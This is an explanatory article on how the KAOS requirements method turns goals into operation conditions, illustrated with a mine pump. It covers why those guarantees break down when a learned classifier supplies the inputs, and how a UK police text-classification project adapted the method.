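# Specifying goals for machine-learning agents when pre-, trigger- and post-conditions do not hold

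## How does requirements engineering turn a goal into conditions on a program's operations?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that determines, before anyone writes the program, what a system should achieve and what its designers may assume about the world. In its goal-oriented branch, engineers write down a system's goals and break them into smaller goals until each can be assigned to one person, device or program. They then translate the goals assigned to software into conditions on the program's operations, which specify when an operation may run, when it must run, and what must be true afterwards. The engineers can prove that a program meeting these conditions achieves the goal. This guarantee fails for an agent that learned its behaviour from data. Understanding why requires some detail about the classical scheme, described here as it appears in KAOS, a method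 from the Université catholique de Louvain whose name stands for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied" (van Lamsweerde and Letier, *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, 2003).

### Goals, agents and refinement

In requirements engineering, a "system" includes both the software and its environment, so a goal describes what they should achieve together. Van Lamsweerde's survey *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) gives "safe transportation" as a high-level goal of a railway and "acceleration command delivered on time" as a low-level one. No single component can achieve safe transportation, which requires the on-board train controllers, the tracking system, the station computers, the communication network and the passengers. KAOS calls each of these an agent, an active part of the system that has some choice in how it behaves and can therefore take responsibility for a goal.

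Engineers derive low-level goals from high-level ones by refinement. An AND-refinement replaces a goal with a set of subgoals that are jointly sufficient for it. An OR-refinement gives alternatives, any one of which is sufficient. Van Lamsweerde's example is the control system of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, where a train must stay far enough behind the one in front to be able to stop. In one design, a central system sends each train a safe speed and acceleration. In another, each train knows the speed and position of the train ahead, and its on-board controller calculates a safe acceleration. Both designs serve the same goal, but the second is fully distributed.

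Refinement stops when a goal can be assigned to a single agent, and such a goal is called a leaf goal. A leaf goal is a requirement if its agent is part of the new software, and an expectation, which the software cannot enforce, if its agent belongs to the environment. In the nuclear plant that van Lamsweerde and Letier analyse, a human operator is expected to press a "block" button only when the plant enters normal start-up or cool-down, and the safety software has to assume that the operator does so.

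The standard small example is a mine with a pump. *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) starts with the goal of keeping the mine from overflowing and refines it to "the pump is on when the water is high". That goal has three subgoals: something detects the high water, the pump's switch goes on when high water has been detected, and the pump runs when its switch is on. A program, the pump controller, is responsible for the second subgoal.

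Why the middle one only? An agent reads some variables and sets others; in the terms of KAOS it monitors the first and controls the second. The pump controller monitors a flag that signals high water, and it controls the switch. It has no access to the water itself or to the motor. A companion paper by the same authors, *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, makes this into an exact test of whether an agent can realise a goal. The test has a twist. Take the goal "the switch is on whenever the water is actually high". The controller cannot see the water, yet it could satisfy this goal by leaving the pump on for ever. Letier and van Lamsweerde exclude that solution: it must be possible for the agent to meet the goal without being stricter than the goal requires, so that its possible behaviours coincide exactly with the ones the goal admits. (A finished program may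 well be stricter, since it usually has several goals to meet.)

The most obvious reason an agent cannot achieve a goal is that it lacks access to a variable, but the goal may also depend on future values, or outside circumstances may make it impossible. The goal may also have no deadline, in which case the agent could put it off indefinitely and no finite stretch of behaviour would violate it.

### The world and the machine

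Splitting the mine's goal in this way leaves a gap between what people want, which concerns water, and what the program can do, which concerns a flag and a switch. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described how to close such gaps in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). For requirements, Zave has written, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". Their terms, as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page for its students lists them, separate three kinds of statement. A requirement, *R*, describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge, *D*, describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, *S*, is also a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly. The three should stand in this relation:

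*D, S ⊨ R*

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". In words: whenever the domain knowledge is true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* writes the same relation as {SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req, which divides *D* into assumptions and domain properties. Domain properties are descriptive statements that hold whatever the software does, typically because of natural laws. People can negotiate or weaken a goal, but not a domain property. Assumptions are less certain to hold than domain properties. The statements on the left must also be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail anything.

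Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the brake comes off when the engine speed rises. The specification mentions only variables. If the variable for engine speed reads "up", the brake control takes the value "off". To get from one to the other, the engineer assumes that the speed variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speed really rises, and that the control is "off" exactly when the brake is really released. The requirement then follows from the specification by substitution. But the requirement itself rests on the belief that a rising engine speed means the driver wants to start, and a proof can be valid even when a belief in *D* is false. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, and the brake comes off when no one intends to drive away. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident with an Airbus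 A320 landing at Warsaw in the rain may have had a similar origin, in the unstated belief that a plane's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway. A plane that aquaplanes moves along the runway without its wheels turning.

### The pump's two operations

The controller's leaf goal is that the switch is on in the state after the flag is on. In the temporal logic that KAOS uses for goals, this reads:

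*HighWaterFlag = On ⇒ ○ (PumpSwitch = On)*

A state gives every variable a value, and a history is a sequence of states separated by the smallest unit of time. The circle means "in the next state". The double arrow is stronger than an ordinary "if … then" because the implication must hold in every state of the history. The goal thus determines which histories are allowed. It refers to the next state because an agent cannot read a value and react to it within the same instant.

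A program performs operations, each an atomic step from one state to the next, and has no direct way to "make a history admissible". Letier and van Lamsweerde give the controller two operations.

| | SwitchPumpOn | SwitchPumpOff |
|---|---|---|
| Domain precondition | PumpSwitch ≠ On | PumpSwitch ≠ Off |
| Domain postcondition | PumpSwitch = On | PumpSwitch = Off |
| Required trigger condition | HighWaterFlag = On | |
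| Required precondition | | HighWaterFlag ≠ On |

The two domain conditions describe what counts as flipping the switch, but not when the controller should flip it. The required conditions are prescriptive. Engineers add each one to serve a particular goal and keep a link between the condition and that goal. The method calls the derivation of these conditions operationalisation.

There are three kinds of required conditions. A required precondition permits the agent to perform the operation only in states where the condition is true. A required trigger condition obliges the agent to perform the operation once the condition is true, provided the domain precondition is also true. A required postcondition is an additional condition that must hold after every application of the operation. The pump needs no required postcondition, but a train example in van Lamsweerde's survey does. The goal is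 that the train's doors stay closed while it moves, so the operation of moving has the required precondition that the doors are closed and the required postcondition that they are still closed on arrival.

Written ⟦op⟧, the statement that an operation is taking place means that its domain precondition holds now and its domain postcondition holds in the next state. With that, each sort of required condition *R* has an exact translation:

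| Required condition | Role | Meaning in logic |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | permission | ⟦op⟧ ⇒ R |
| Trigger condition | obligation | R ∧ DomPre(op) ⇒ ⟦op⟧ |
| Postcondition | result | ⟦op⟧ ⇒ ○ R |

The implications for permission and obligation run in opposite directions, which leaves the agent some latitude. When the flag is off, the controller may start the pump but doesn't have to. Van Lamsweerde's *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* distinguishes two ways to settle this choice when engineers make such a model executable. An eager agent acts as soon as it is permitted to, and a lazy agent acts only when it is obliged to.

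Suppose an engineer writes the trigger on SwitchPumpOn but forgets the precondition on SwitchPumpOff, which is easy to do because the goal is about turning the pump on. If the water is high, the flag is on, and the pump is already running, then the trigger has no effect, because SwitchPumpOn applies only to a switch that is off. Without the precondition, the controller may apply SwitchPumpOff. One time unit later the switch is off although the flag was on, so the goal has failed even though every stated condition held.

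Together, the two conditions guarantee that whenever the flag is on, the switch is on in the next state. If the switch is off, the trigger requires the controller to turn it on, so it is on in the next state. If the switch is already on, it stays on, because any step from on to off is by definition an application of SwitchPumpOff, which the precondition forbids while the flag is on.

The second case depends on the definition of SwitchPumpOff, which covers every step from on to off, whatever else that step may count as. If a colleague later adds an emergency stop that also turns the switch off, the precondition applies to that operation too, and nobody has to redo the proof. In many specification languages, by contrast, nothing changes unless a listed operation changes it. Under that convention, the trigger alone would have been enough while the model contained no SwitchPumpOff, but the proof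 would have failed once someone added the operation for another purpose. Letier and van Lamsweerde avoided the convention because they wanted engineers to be able to build a model piece by piece.

### When do the conditions guarantee the goal?

For a goal *G* and required conditions *R₁* to *Rₙ*, Letier and van Lamsweerde call the operationalisation correct if it passes three tests.

1. Completeness: ⟦R₁⟧, …, ⟦Rₙ⟧ ⊨ G. The conditions together entail the goal.
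2. Consistency: ⟦R₁⟧, …, ⟦Rₙ⟧ ⊭ false. The conditions do not contradict one another.
3. Minimality: G ⊨ ⟦R₁⟧, …, ⟦Rₙ⟧. The goal entails the conditions, so they demand nothing beyond it.

The forgotten precondition was a failure of completeness. Forbidding SwitchPumpOff altogether would be a failure of minimality. The goal would still follow and the conditions would be consistent, but the pump could never stop once it had started, even though the goal allows it to be off while the flag is off. This rule repeats the problem of the always-on controller. Conditions that pass the first and third tests are logically equivalent to the goal, which they restate as rules about operations.

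The consistency test is weaker than it looks, since it takes only one history that satisfies all the conditions to pass it. The mine shows how a clash can slip through. In the version that Degiovanni, Alrajeh and colleagues (2014) use in *Automated Goal Operationalisation Based on Interpolation and SAT Solving*, the pump must also be off when there is methane in the mine. Treat that goal like the first and SwitchPumpOff acquires a trigger, "methane is present", alongside its precondition, "the flag is not on". If methane and high water arrive together while the pump is running, the controller must switch it off and may not. Yet some histories satisfy both conditions, namely those in which the combination never arises, so the second test finds no fault. KAOS has a separate rule for this:

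*ReqTrig ∧ DomPre ⇒ ReqPre*

Whenever an agent is obliged to perform an operation, it must also be permitted to perform it. Letier and van Lamsweerde attribute violations of this rule to conflicts between goals, and think it better to resolve those conflicts in the goals than to change the operations. The goals for Degiovanni and colleagues' pump already include such a resolution, because the high-water goal applies only when there is no methane.

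Checking the three tests by hand is tedious and invites mistakes, as Letier and van Lamsweerde admit. Their remedy is a catalogue of patterns, each proved once. The one behind the pump is called Immediate Achieve and covers every goal of the form *C ⇒ ○ T*, where *C* is a current condition and *T* a target. It prescribes two operations:

- One takes the system from ¬T to T, with the required trigger condition C.
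- The other takes it from T to ¬T, with the required precondition ¬C.

Completeness then comes down to a short entailment, which a temporal-logic verifier called STeP can check:

*(C ∧ ¬T ⇒ ○ T) ∧ (T ∧ ○ ¬T ⇒ ¬C) ⊨ (C ⇒ ○ T)*

Substituting "the flag is on" for *C* and "the switch is on" for *T* gives the pump's conditions, along with their proof. Substituting "the wheels pulse" for *C* and "reverse thrust is enabled" for *T* gives a correct pair of operations for an autopilot. The pattern also works as a checklist. An engineer who has written only the trigger will find the missing precondition by comparing the draft with the pattern.

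A goal with a deadline needs a different pattern. Suppose an alarm must sound within *d* time units of a critical methane reading. The deadline pattern puts a trigger on the operation that raises the alarm, and the trigger becomes true only when the reading was critical *d* − 1 units ago and the alarm has been off ever since. This is the last moment when the controller can still meet the deadline. An earlier trigger would be safer, but it would require more than the goal does and so fail the minimality test. As evidence that a small catalogue of patterns can cover many specifications, Letier and van Lamsweerde cite a survey by Dwyer and colleagues, in which 92 per cent of 555 published specifications matched a pattern. Many of their goal patterns come from that survey. The survey counted the forms of properties, but did not test whether engineers derive better operations with patterns than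 without.

Engineers may use domain properties when they refine a goal into subgoals, as in *D, S ⊨ R*, but not when they operationalise a leaf goal, so *D* does not appear in the completeness test. Letier and van Lamsweerde exclude these properties because the agent responsible for a goal may not rely on them to realise it. (Van Lamsweerde later wrote in *From Worlds to Machines* that such proofs often do need descriptive properties, and cited this work, but the formal definition of 2002 does not allow them.) The refinement into subgoals must therefore cover whether the sensor detects the water and whether the motor responds to the switch. The last step, from leaf goal to operations, involves only variables that the controller reads or sets. It holds for every sequence of inputs, so the controller still meets its goal if the sensor breaks and the mine floods.

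### How far did people use it?

Almost all the evidence on how the method works in practice comes from its inventors. In 2002 Letier and van Lamsweerde wrote that their experience with operationalisation patterns was limited and came mostly from case studies in the literature. They were hopeful because a consulting company had used the related patterns for refining goals in more than 15 industrial projects. By 2004, according to van Lamsweerde's keynote *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: A Roundtrip from Research to Practice*, a university spin-off had applied KAOS in about 20 projects, including an air traffic control study, a hospital emergency service and a newspaper's back office. He reported that the models for seven of these systems contained between 56 and 640 goals. He also reported that customers in most projects found the requirements document far better than those they had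 seen before, but the keynote does not compare these projects with ones run in another way.

Most of those projects involved no formal analysis. The engineers drew the goal graphs, wrote the definitions in prose and used the refinement patterns informally, as a guide to what might be missing. Formal logic was available as an option for critical parts of a system, which van Lamsweerde calls a second button.

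One likely reason is effort. Degiovanni and colleagues observe that operationalisation generally demands significant effort from the engineer, and they set out to automate it. Their procedure starts with operations that the controller may always perform but never has to. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs, then looks for a run that violates a goal. For the methane goal, it finds one in which methane appears and the controller switches the pump on anyway. A solver extracts the offending condition, "methane is present and the pump is on", from the contradiction between that run and the goal. It then works back through the last operation to the state before it, where methane was already present. If no trigger obliges the controller to start the pump in that state, the tool adds "no methane" to the required precondition of SwitchPumpOn and searches again. It stops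 when the checker finds no more violations, or when it finds a violation that no change to the conditions can remove.

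## Which of these conditions fail for a learned agent, and why?

In Letier and van Lamsweerde's model, a sensor monitors the water level in the mine and controls the high-water flag. Suppose engineers replace this sensor with a camera over the water and a neural network trained on photographs that people have labelled "high" or "not high". For each new image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1, and the flag goes on when the score passes 0.5. The pump controller keeps its two operations and all their conditions.

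### The conditions one by one

The domain conditions still hold, because they only describe what flipping the switch means. The required trigger condition and the required precondition also still hold as instructions to the controller, which can still read whether the flag is on. But the flag now holds an estimate, and both conditions depend on it. If the network misses high water, the trigger no longer obliges the controller to start the pump, and the precondition on SwitchPumpOff lets it stop a running pump. A single error therefore removes both protections, and the mine can flood even though the controller meets its own leaf goal throughout.

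So the difficulty is with the network's leaf goal, which is that the flag is on exactly when the water is high. To operationalise this goal in the classical way, an engineer would give the network an operation that raises the flag and write a trigger condition for it. The condition can't be "the water is high", because the network receives only pixels. "The image shows high water" is about the pixels, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula over their values, which is why the network has to be trained. "The score is above 0.5" is easy to write, and the network always satisfies it, but so would a network that scored images at random.

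A required postcondition could state that the flag matches the water after every classification. Letier and van Lamsweerde's formalism does not allow this, because a postcondition may mention only variables that the operation may change, and classifying an image does not change the water. A more serious practical problem is that the classifier can be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a tutorial on supervising neural networks in operation, lists ways in which an object detector goes wrong: it misses an object, reports a "ghost" that isn't there, or gets the size wrong. While the system runs, there is no true answer to compare the output with. If the mine had a second, reliable reading of the water, it could connect that to the pump and do without the camera.

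Engineers can make the comparison later, on images that someone has labelled. They also need those labels to state the condition, because without a formula, "correct" means "what a competent person would say about this image", and only the labelled images define that precisely. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which discusses how learned components combine, adds that developers do not expect a model to be right on every input, even where each prediction is clearly right or wrong. A required postcondition allows no exceptions, so a component that is expected to make occasional mistakes cannot satisfy one.

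The minimality test also changes, because engineers can prove that a programmed controller doesn't run the pump all the time, but for a network they have to count false alarms. A network that flags every image never misses high water, but it keeps the pump running forever, like the always-on controller that Letier and van Lamsweerde ruled out. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is perfect, but its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, drops to the share of images that show high water.

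### Where the proof stops

With the camera in place, high water has to show up in the image, and the network has to raise the flag for such images, before the controller can respond. The completeness proof still holds for the controller, but it does not cover the network.

The engineers have only a test result for the network, such as 9,990 correct answers on 10,000 labelled images. This implies nothing about future images unless they resemble the tested ones. That resemblance depends on the lamps, the dust and the season, not on the software, so it is a domain property, which the classical completeness test does not allow as a premise. Even if the test allowed it, the proof would still fail, because entailment requires the goal to hold in every history that satisfies the premises, and one such history containing an error refutes it. Together, the test result and a premise about resemblance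 can support at most a rate of success.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the premise. Let the network err on 1 per cent of images from a clean lens and on 20 per cent of images from a fogged one. If 5 per cent of images are fogged, the overall error rate is

*0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 0.02*

If half of them are fogged, the error rate is about 0.105, a fivefold rise without any change to the network. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) describes a similar case. A Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease was less accurate in Thai hospitals than in the laboratory. About 20 per cent of the hospitals' images fell short of the quality that the developers had assumed in training and evaluation.

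KAOS goals raise a further difficulty, because most of them, like the pump's, say "always". Let the network be right with probability *p* at each step, and let its errors be independent. The probability that it makes no error in *n* steps is then *pⁿ*, and

*0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

At ten images a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing them without an error, the network must make no more than about one error per 100,000 images.

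The assumption that errors are independent is probably false here, because consecutive images of the same water look almost alike. A network could be right on every image in 999 mines and wrong on every image in the thousandth. It would also be right 99.9 per cent of the time on average, but a mine picked at random would get through 1,000 steps without an error with probability 0.999. If instead each run of 1,000 images contained exactly one error, no mine would get through without one. The error rate per step therefore barely constrains the probability of meeting an "always" goal, and engineers also need to know how errors cluster.

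Whether misses cluster matters just as much if the goal is relaxed. Suppose the pump may start at any time within thirty seconds of high water, which gives the network 300 images in which to detect it. If misses were independent, even at a rate of 10 per cent, the network would practically never miss high water in all 300, but a fogged lens could make it do so.

### Four things that "probabilistic" can mean

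People usually summarize these failures by calling learned agents probabilistic, a word that covers at least four different things, and a remedy for one of them can be useless against another. *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* (Alrajeh, Nowack and colleagues, 2026), which applies KAOS to classifiers for a British police agency, states that a learned agent's operation "produces a probabilistic output rather than a deterministic state transition". It attributes the uncertainty to imperfect predictions and to features that are only partly observable in a text.

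Once trained, the mine's network is a fixed function that gives the same image the same score every time. A text classifier like those in the police system is normally deterministic too, although developers read its output as a probability. Chance enters through the inputs, because nobody knows which images will arrive. Running the network three times and taking a majority vote therefore gains nothing, since all three runs fail on the same images.

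Language models usually add randomness when generating text. They compute a probability for each possible next word fragment and draw one, so the same request can produce different answers. An operator can therefore learn something by repeating a request and comparing the answers. Having the model always take the most likely fragment removes most of the variation, but the answer may then be wrong in the same way each time.

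If mud covers the lens, high and low water produce identical images. Any function from images to flags must treat these images alike, so if the water is high in 30 per cent of them, it errs on at least 30 per cent. Collecting more training photographs can't bring the error below that level, but a wiper or a second sensor could. In classical KAOS, an agent either monitors a variable or it doesn't. Alrajeh and colleagues found that whether their classifiers could monitor a variable depended on whether the text contained signs of the thing sought, and on whether a model could recognise those signs reliably.

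Finally, people may disagree about the right answer. Two inspectors look at the same clear photograph of water lapping at the mark, and only one of them labels it "high". If they disagree on a tenth of the images, a network that always agrees with the first inspector is 90 per cent accurate by the second's labels. The mine can settle the matter with a ruler. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that no measurement could settle, a classifier for the proposals that Brazilian citizens submit to a national platform. The request to "classify the proposals by theme" did not specify what counts as a theme or whose vocabulary to follow. More data would not have answered these questions, so the team had to make a choice. It eventually adopted a government taxonomy because of its official standing, although the taxonomy's terms are far from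 the words citizens use. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) describes a related problem in the car industry, where vague instructions for collecting and annotating data leave the requirements ambiguous and make safety-critical software harder to verify.

### Why a score of 0.97 does not mean "right 97 times in 100"

The network's score is not a reliable substitute for the missing guarantee, because a score of 0.97 for an image does not necessarily mean that the water is high with probability 0.97.

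Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels in the training set. This does not ensure that 97 per cent of future images with a score of 0.97 will show high water. Scores that match frequencies in this way are called "calibrated", and checking calibration takes labelled data. An engineer collects, say, 1,000 images with scores near 0.9 and counts how many show high water. If only 700 do, the network is overconfident in that range. The result applies only to images like those in the sample, so a network calibrated on clean images may still give 0.97 to fogged ones and be wrong about most of them.

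Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the water is high in 5 per cent of images, a network that gives every image a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but its flag never goes on.

Even a properly measured success rate may not carry over to the mine, because precision depends on how common high water is. Suppose the network flags 95 per cent of the images that show high water and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those that don't. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of its alarms are true. If only one image in a hundred shows high water, the figure is

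*(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16*

and five alarms in six are false. One of the four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed complained that most people do not understand this dependence. The data scientist preferred to report how much better a model does than random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15 per cent of a population, a model that finds them with a precision of 60 per cent is four times as good as chance, though 60 per cent on its own sounds poor.

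Alrajeh and colleagues distinguish the score their models return for each piece of text from precision and recall, which are measured over a labelled set. The thresholds that replace postconditions apply to precision and recall. One investigator told them that a confidence score might increase users' trust in the tool. Users would have good reason for that trust only after someone had compared the scores with the outcomes.

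### Unreliable sensors are an old problem

A requirements engineer might reply that none of this is new, since sensors have always failed and KAOS has had ways to handle such failures for more than twenty years.

When an agent cannot monitor something that its goal mentions, Letier and van Lamsweerde introduce a variable that the agent can monitor and split the goal in two. One part has the agent react to the new variable. The other, an accuracy goal, requires the variable to match the world, and a different agent is responsible for it. For example, an autopilot cannot monitor whether a plane's wheels are turning, so it reacts to electrical pulses, and a wheel sensor is responsible for producing pulses exactly when the wheels turn. Variants of the technique allow for tolerances and delays. The responsible agent can be a person rather than a programmed component. In their model of London's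 ambulance service, a control assistant has to ensure that the form for each incident records its true location.

KAOS also accounts for failures by such agents. In their 2000 paper *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that first drafts of goals tend to be too ideal. They have engineers search for obstacles, which are undesirable but possible conditions that prevent a goal from being satisfied. Their checklist includes WrongBelief, where an agent's information about an object differs from the object's actual state. One type of WrongBelief is WrongInference, where an agent draws a wrong conclusion from the information it has, which is a fair description of a misclassified image. Engineers can respond by assigning the goal to another agent, adding a goal that prevents the obstacle, weakening the original goal until it covers the bad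 case, or tolerating the obstacle.

On this account, the camera and its network are one more sensor with an accuracy goal, and their errors are obstacles. That seems right as a description of how the model should look, because it lets an engineer reason about the network's errors without changing the controller's proof.

The comparison is weaker for the accuracy goal itself. The manufacturer of a float switch, a common device for detecting high water, can state that it closes when the water lifts the float past a certain height, give or take a centimetre, and can explain why from the float's buoyancy and the length of its arm. Tests then check a claim that could be made before there were any test data. The manufacturer can use the same knowledge to predict how the switch will fail, such as through a jammed float or a corroded contact. Van Lamsweerde and Letier's formal method for finding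 obstacles needs this kind of knowledge. It starts from the negation of a goal and works back, through known properties of the domain, to conditions that would cause the failure. Engineers rarely know such properties for a neural network, so the search tends to end at "wrong inference" without identifying which images will cause one.

Often the concept also lacks a definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define a pedestrian in logic, as an object in the image with two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. Applying this formula to an array of pixels requires definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to define than "pedestrian". The formula also states only a sufficient condition, so a pedestrian whose legs are behind a parked car may not satisfy it. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly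 automated vehicles* (2021) calls the training data an implicit specification of what a car should detect, and considers neither the requirement nor the data mathematically precise.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) therefore treats the dataset as part of the system's specification. Like any other part, the data must then be correct, consistent and complete, and to be complete, they must be representative. This is sensible, but it deprives the engineers of an independent check. If the people who assemble the data never think of wheelchair users, both the definition of a pedestrian and the test of whether the detector meets it will leave them out. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and describes the trained model as a specification learned from data. Taken literally, that would mean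 the model could never violate its specification, and one could ask only whether anyone wants the behaviour it specifies.

The reply has less force for the mine than for the car. Water level has a definition in centimetres that owes nothing to photographs, so the accuracy goal is perfectly clear, and what the engineers lack is an account of which images mislead the network. A simulator can sometimes narrow that gap. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes describing each scene by a list of parameters *s*, letting a simulator *g* draw the image, and requiring the perception component *p* to recover the parameters to within a tolerance ε:

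*for every s: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε*

This is a formal specification of a perception task, and it doesn't depend on a test set. It covers only the images that the simulator can generate, so the engineers still have to argue that real images are like the simulated ones.

Agents were unreliable and needed accuracy goals before machine learning. A learned component differs in that it belongs to the new software, so in KAOS its leaf goal counts as a requirement and not as an expectation. Yet its developers are in much the same position as they are with the control assistant: they can choose the agent carefully, train it and monitor it, but they can't derive its success from conditions on its operations. With a concept like "pedestrian", they also have to define success through examples. The ambulance service couldn't derive its staff's success from such conditions either, but it hardly needed examples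 to define success, because an incident has a location whatever is written on the form.

### What practitioners report

Practitioners' accounts partly fit this diagnosis. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from early 2022 with complete responses from 188 people in 25 countries. Asked which activities were most difficult when defining requirements for learned systems, 57 per cent of those who answered chose aligning requirements with data, as one would expect if data partly serve as the specification. More, 67 per cent, chose managing customers' expectations, a familiar complaint about all kinds of software. Alves and colleagues conclude that practices differ from those in conventional projects but the underlying problems are comparable, which supports the view that many of these problems predate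 machine learning. The survey used a convenience sample, and only two respondents described themselves as requirements engineers.

Customers' expectations are hard to manage partly because developers cannot promise a result. Maalej and colleagues cite a survey of 278 practitioners by Ishikawa and Yoshioka, who blamed most engineering difficulties in machine-learning projects on customers' excessive expectations or on poor understanding of the customers. Vogelsang and Borg quote the same survey's explanation that developers cannot estimate or guarantee accuracy in advance, so they cannot agree on a specification at the start and check the product against it at the end.

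About 17 per cent of respondents to Alves and colleagues' survey said that their projects did not document requirements at all. In the Brazilian project, Ferreira and colleagues examined 43 documents and other artefacts, interviewed six participants, and reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria that had guided the work over 15 months. The team had formally recorded only 40 per cent of these. It judged the classifier by technical metrics, expert opinion and political considerations, and the people involved never agreed on a threshold for what was good enough. This is a single case, and the first author was an engineer on the team, which gave the researchers unusual access but also a stake in how the project was portrayed.

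Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 developers of agents built on language models and found that teams work out their requirements as they go. A team decides roughly what it needs, builds an agent, observes its behaviour and revises the requirements, repeatedly. Over time the requirement turns from a fixed specification into criteria for judging behaviour. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), these criteria increasingly take the form of reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds that the team uses to test the system throughout its life. Cannavale and colleagues argue that the engineering problem is new because older methods such as KAOS assume agents whose reasoning an engineer wrote by hand. That assumption holds for the pump controller, but not for the train passengers,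 plant operators and ambulance staff to whom KAOS also assigns goals.

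## What replaced the conditions in a police system built on learned classifiers?

Since late 2020, researchers from four British universities have worked with a UK law enforcement agency on a tool that helps investigators decide which suspects in online child sexual abuse cases to examine first. The tool processes text, such as chat logs and forum posts, and flags passages with features relevant to an investigation. Alrajeh and colleagues designed it with KAOS, which they chose for its formal semantics. They kept the method's goals, refinements and agents, but replaced the required conditions for the learned classifiers with a different kind of specification.

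Their paper is an experience report on a single unnamed agency. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the data, the trained models and most of the functional goals, so nobody outside the project can check the results. The tool is a prototype, and they report no results from its use in real investigations.

### From interviews to thirty goals

The team held 12 interviews with investigators from three units that had different tasks. One interview had two participants. Security rules prohibited recording, so the interviewers took summary notes. Two researchers, a psychologist and a software engineer, then independently extracted goals from the notes. They agreed on 429 goals and had to discuss 474. Their agreement improved after they settled on terms and a format. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first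 three interviews and between 0.62 and 0.86 for the rest.

After removing duplicates, the team had 557 unique goals, though the number probably depends on how strictly one merges similar statements. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that appears to use largely the same interviews, reports 827 requirements from 12 participants.

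Of the 557 goals, 58 concerned qualities such as speed and 499 concerned functions. The team classed 203 of the functional goals as assumptions about the environment and kept 30 of the other 296 for the prototype. It assigned 15 of these to learned agents, 13 to ordinary software and two to investigators. (Alrajeh and colleagues call all 30 "software requirements", although in KAOS a goal assigned to a person is an expectation.)

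The team could give a goal to a learned agent if observable features of the text approximated what the goal was about and the team had labelled examples of those features. People or ordinary software handled goals that depended on facts outside the text, lacked data, or demanded high precision, such as deciding whether a case crosses a legal threshold.

### Data elicitation as a step of KAOS

In classical KAOS, engineers can define the objects that goals mention, such as a mine or a pump, before collecting any data. This did not work for the police goals because investigators used phrases like "high harm", which people understood differently and the team could not refine into anything precise. The team therefore added a step called data elicitation, alongside the work on goals, in which it looked for sources of data, assessed their quality and labelled them. The agency supplied text from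 339 cases.

| Source of the text | Cases | Pages | Behavioural annotations | Linguistic annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Web chat logs, forums and messages | 53 | 825 | 13,198 | 26,621 |
| Dark Web forums and messages | 145 | 3,766 | 25,100 | 42,424 |
| Group chats in messaging apps | 8 | 54 | 2,732 | 5,819 |
| A public chat room | 133 | 444 | 47,946 | 36,058 |
| Total | 339 | 5,089 | 88,976 | 110,922 |

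Psychologists and linguists annotated the text with codes, each a label with a definition and a description of how to recognise what it covers. The team started with 351 behavioural and 56 linguistic codes from earlier research and ended with 636 and 173. Whenever it merged or split a behavioural code, it reviewed the datasets it had already labelled. It also checked several times whether different annotators agreed, but Alrajeh and colleagues publish no figures for this. The kappa scores above cover only the goals from the interviews.

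The public chat room supplied less than a tenth of the pages but more than half of the behavioural annotations, so a model's measured performance could depend largely on how well it handles that room's language.

To connect the labels with the goals, four of the researchers who had coded the Dark Web data drafted a mapping from codes to the objects in the goal model. For example, one category of offence corresponds to two codes that describe an image's content, and both must be present. Alrajeh and colleagues join the two codes with the symbol ⊕, which logicians usually read as "one or the other, but not both", so the notation would need a definition before anyone could reason with it formally. When an object had no matching code, the team tried to add one or asked for more data, and if neither was possible, it changed the goal.

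The final mapping links 30 objects to 106 behavioural codes (17 per cent of that codebook) and 59 linguistic codes (34 per cent). Most of the codes therefore served no goal within the prototype's scope. In later rounds, the team focused on codes it could trace to a goal. Alrajeh and colleagues propose adding a data model to KAOS to record datasets, labels and indicators such as coverage and balance, and to link these to the goals and agents that depend on them. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) instead applies goal modelling to the data requirements.

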